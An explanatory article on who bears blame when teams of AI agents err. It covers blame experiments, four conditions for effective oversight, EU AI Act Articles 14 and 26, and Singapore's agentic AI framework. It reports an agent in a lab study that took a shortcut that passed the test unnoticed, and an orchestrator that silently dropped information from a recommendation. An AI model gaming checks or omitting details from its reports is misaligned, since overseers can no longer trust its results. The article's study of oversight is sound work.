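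When people know who did what, they assign more blame to whoever chose the harmful method. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) described an AI that hacked bank accounts for a user. If the user had asked only for money, participants rated the AI's blame at 74 out of 100 and the user's at 50. If the user had ordered the hacking, the ratings were 47 for the AI and 87 for the user.

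Another of their experiments comes closer to a team of agents. It split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, the user's blame fell to 28 points, even though the instruction was the same in both versions. The model received 70 points and the tool 79. Participants could give each party any amount of blame, so blaming the AI more did not require blaming the user less. Adding a developer to the story also lowered the user's ratings. If this carries over to agent teams, a user may seem less to blame just because more agents took part. But the groups compared were recruited separately, and the story was about a crime, not an honest mistake.

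Nguyen and colleagues studied what happens to blame that people first place on the AI. In November 2026, they reported an experiment with 199 Americans acting as jurors. Each judged two of four cases, one of which involved an AI system that deleted a business's data. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the company offering the AI, the user and the AI itself. They then learned that an AI cannot bear legal fault and divided it again. The table shows one participant's answers and two ways of redistributing the AI's share:

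| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| First answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Company takes the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| All shares grow in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

About 36% of participants blamed the AI in at least one case. In 73% of the answers that did so, some of the AI's share later went to the victim or the user instead of the company. Much of this comes from scaling up everyone's share in proportion. In 27% of the answers that blamed the AI, the victim or user received more than their proportional share, as in the answer in the table. In the laptop case, the firm is both the user and the victim, so blame shifted to either one falls on the firm.

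None of these experiments involved several agents with separate duties, so there is still little evidence on how people would divide blame between an orchestrator, a reviewer and a manager.

### Four conditions for real oversight

Knowing what a supervisor needs helps in deciding whether blame is fair. Passi and Singh studied those needs in a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists were testing how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex performed ordinary research tasks. The research institute Data & Society published their report in July 2026.

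In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It used one fly to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated each fly's average speed and then averaged across all the flies. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result passed the test. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked.

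Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The program still runs and the graph looks plausible despite the error.

Passi and Singh conclude that effective oversight requires the supervisor to know what the system can do and how it fails, observe its intermediate steps, control what it may do, and be able to intervene in time. Intervention depends on the other three conditions, because being able to pause a system is of little use to a supervisor who can't tell when to do it. In the systems they observed, builders mostly emphasised intervention, partly because adding a confirmation prompt is easier than giving a usable account of what an agent has done.

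A complete log does not guarantee that a user will observe what the agents did. Passi and Singh cite an example from other researchers in which a team of five agents wrote 7,230 words of messages about one simple question. The laboratory team mostly examined finished runs, so the fieldwork gives good evidence of how experts find hidden errors but less of how managers supervise agents as they work. Passi and Singh also did not test whether people catch more mistakes when all four conditions are met.

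### When it is fair to hold the user to account

Passi and Singh describe conditions for good oversight, but the same list can test whether blame is fair, since it covers what a person could have known and done:

| Condition | Fair to blame the manager | Unfair |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Knowledge | The firm had explained that summaries can lose details and that the reviewer checked only arithmetic | The product described the comparison only as "reviewed" |
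| Observation | The manager could open both workers' reports from the recommendation | The manager saw only the recommendation, or a log too long to read |
| Control | The manager could change the briefs | Another department had fixed the briefs |
| Timely intervention | The order waited until the manager had time to open two quotes | The manager had five minutes, or the order had already gone out |

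If users lack something they need to supervise the agents, responsibility moves to whoever could have provided it. That would be the vendor if the record is unreadable, and the firm if users lack time, training or authority.

In the laptop case, the workers' reports were available and no order could go out without approval. The firm can fairly ask why the manager accepted a plan that didn't require any agent to check that both prices included tax, despite knowing that tax mattered. It would be less fair to blame the manager for not noticing that the orchestrator had dropped a sentence, because nothing in the recommendation suggested an omission.

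### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act contains similar conditions, but only for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two kinds. One is AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and needs an outside assessment. The other is AI put to a use on the Act's list, which includes selecting job applicants but not buying laptops.

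The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system or put it on the market under their own name, from deployers. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur gives the Act's definition of a deployer as a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The laptop firm is a deployer, but someone buying a laptop for home use is not.

For high-risk systems, the official texts on the European Commission's *Article 14* page and the European Commission's *Article 26* page cover much of the same ground as the four conditions:

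| Condition | Article 14: the system must enable supervisors to | Article 26: the deployer must |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Knowledge | Understand its abilities and limits, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | Choose people with the necessary competence and training |
| Observation | Monitor its operation and interpret its output | Monitor it and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
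| Control | Disregard, override or reverse its output | Give supervisors authority and support |
| Timely intervention | Stop it safely | Suspend use if it may present a risk, and report serious incidents |

Neither article applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. It entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

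The laptop firm already has one duty under the Act, which since February 2025 has required all providers and deployers to address their staff's AI literacy. The Act first required them to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, but the Omnibus weakened this to taking measures that support it.

A firm can also take on a provider's duties by changing what a system is for. If the laptop firm told its purchasing agents to rank job applicants instead, it could turn an ordinary system into a high-risk one and become responsible for the system's design as well as its use. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on this rule.

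### Where the Act leaves teams of agents

Articles 14 and 26 refer throughout to "the high-risk AI system" and do not mention several agents, orchestrators or handoffs. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act* explains that the rules for AI systems cover agents, which are not a separate legal category. Some legal commentators read the draft guidelines as treating an orchestrator and its workers as one system, so a firm could not avoid the rules by splitting a high-risk decision among several agents.

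This settles whether the Act applies to a team but not how a person should supervise one. The two articles do not specify whether the supervisor must see each handoff or be able to stop one agent while the others continue. They require deployers to keep logs, but a log can miss which agent delegated a task to which. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (2026), agent A gives agent B a task, and B obtains sensitive data from an outside service. The log records B's request but not that A assigned the task.

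Hacker and Holweg argue that oversight needs to shift towards the orchestration layer, where interactions between agents create new risks. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that high-risk agent systems cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace.

Even where Articles 14 and 26 apply, they do not set compensation. A firm would not automatically owe anyone 3,200 euros for breaking them, and it could still lose the money if it had followed them.

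### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore has published guidance specifically for AI agents. The digital ministry's January announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), calls it the first comprehensive guide of its kind for businesses. FutureCIO's *Singapore Unveils New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* lists the framework's four parts: limiting agents' powers and access in advance, making humans "meaningfully accountable" through checkpoints that require their approval, applying technical controls, and enabling users to act responsibly. To enable users to act responsibly, organisations should tell them what an agent can do, train them to oversee it and give them a contact for reporting malfunctions, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore Governance Framework for Agentic AI Launched* (2026).

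The framework would be more useful to the laptop firm than Articles 14 and 26 because it is not limited to high-risk uses and covers teams of agents more explicitly. Global Biz Outlook's *Singapore Strengthens AI Governance with New Agentic AI Framework Update* reports that version 1.5, released on 20 May 2026, addresses risks from several agents working together. But the framework is guidance. It recommends measures and does not decide who pays for a loss.

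### Agreeing on the answer in advance

The firm can settle much of this before the agents start. Passi and Singh advise deployers to adopt a system only if they get access to logs and the right to an independent assessment. They also recommend specifying who can stop the agents, demand a rerun or reject a result, and giving those people time to do this work.

For the laptops, the firm could add three lines to the assignment table. The purchasing manager answers for the decision and has half an hour to check each recommendation and the authority to reject it. The purchasing department's budget covers a loss if the manager made the agreed checks. The vendor must supply the full trace within a set number of days, and its contract states which losses the vendor will cover if the software fails to show a worker's report.
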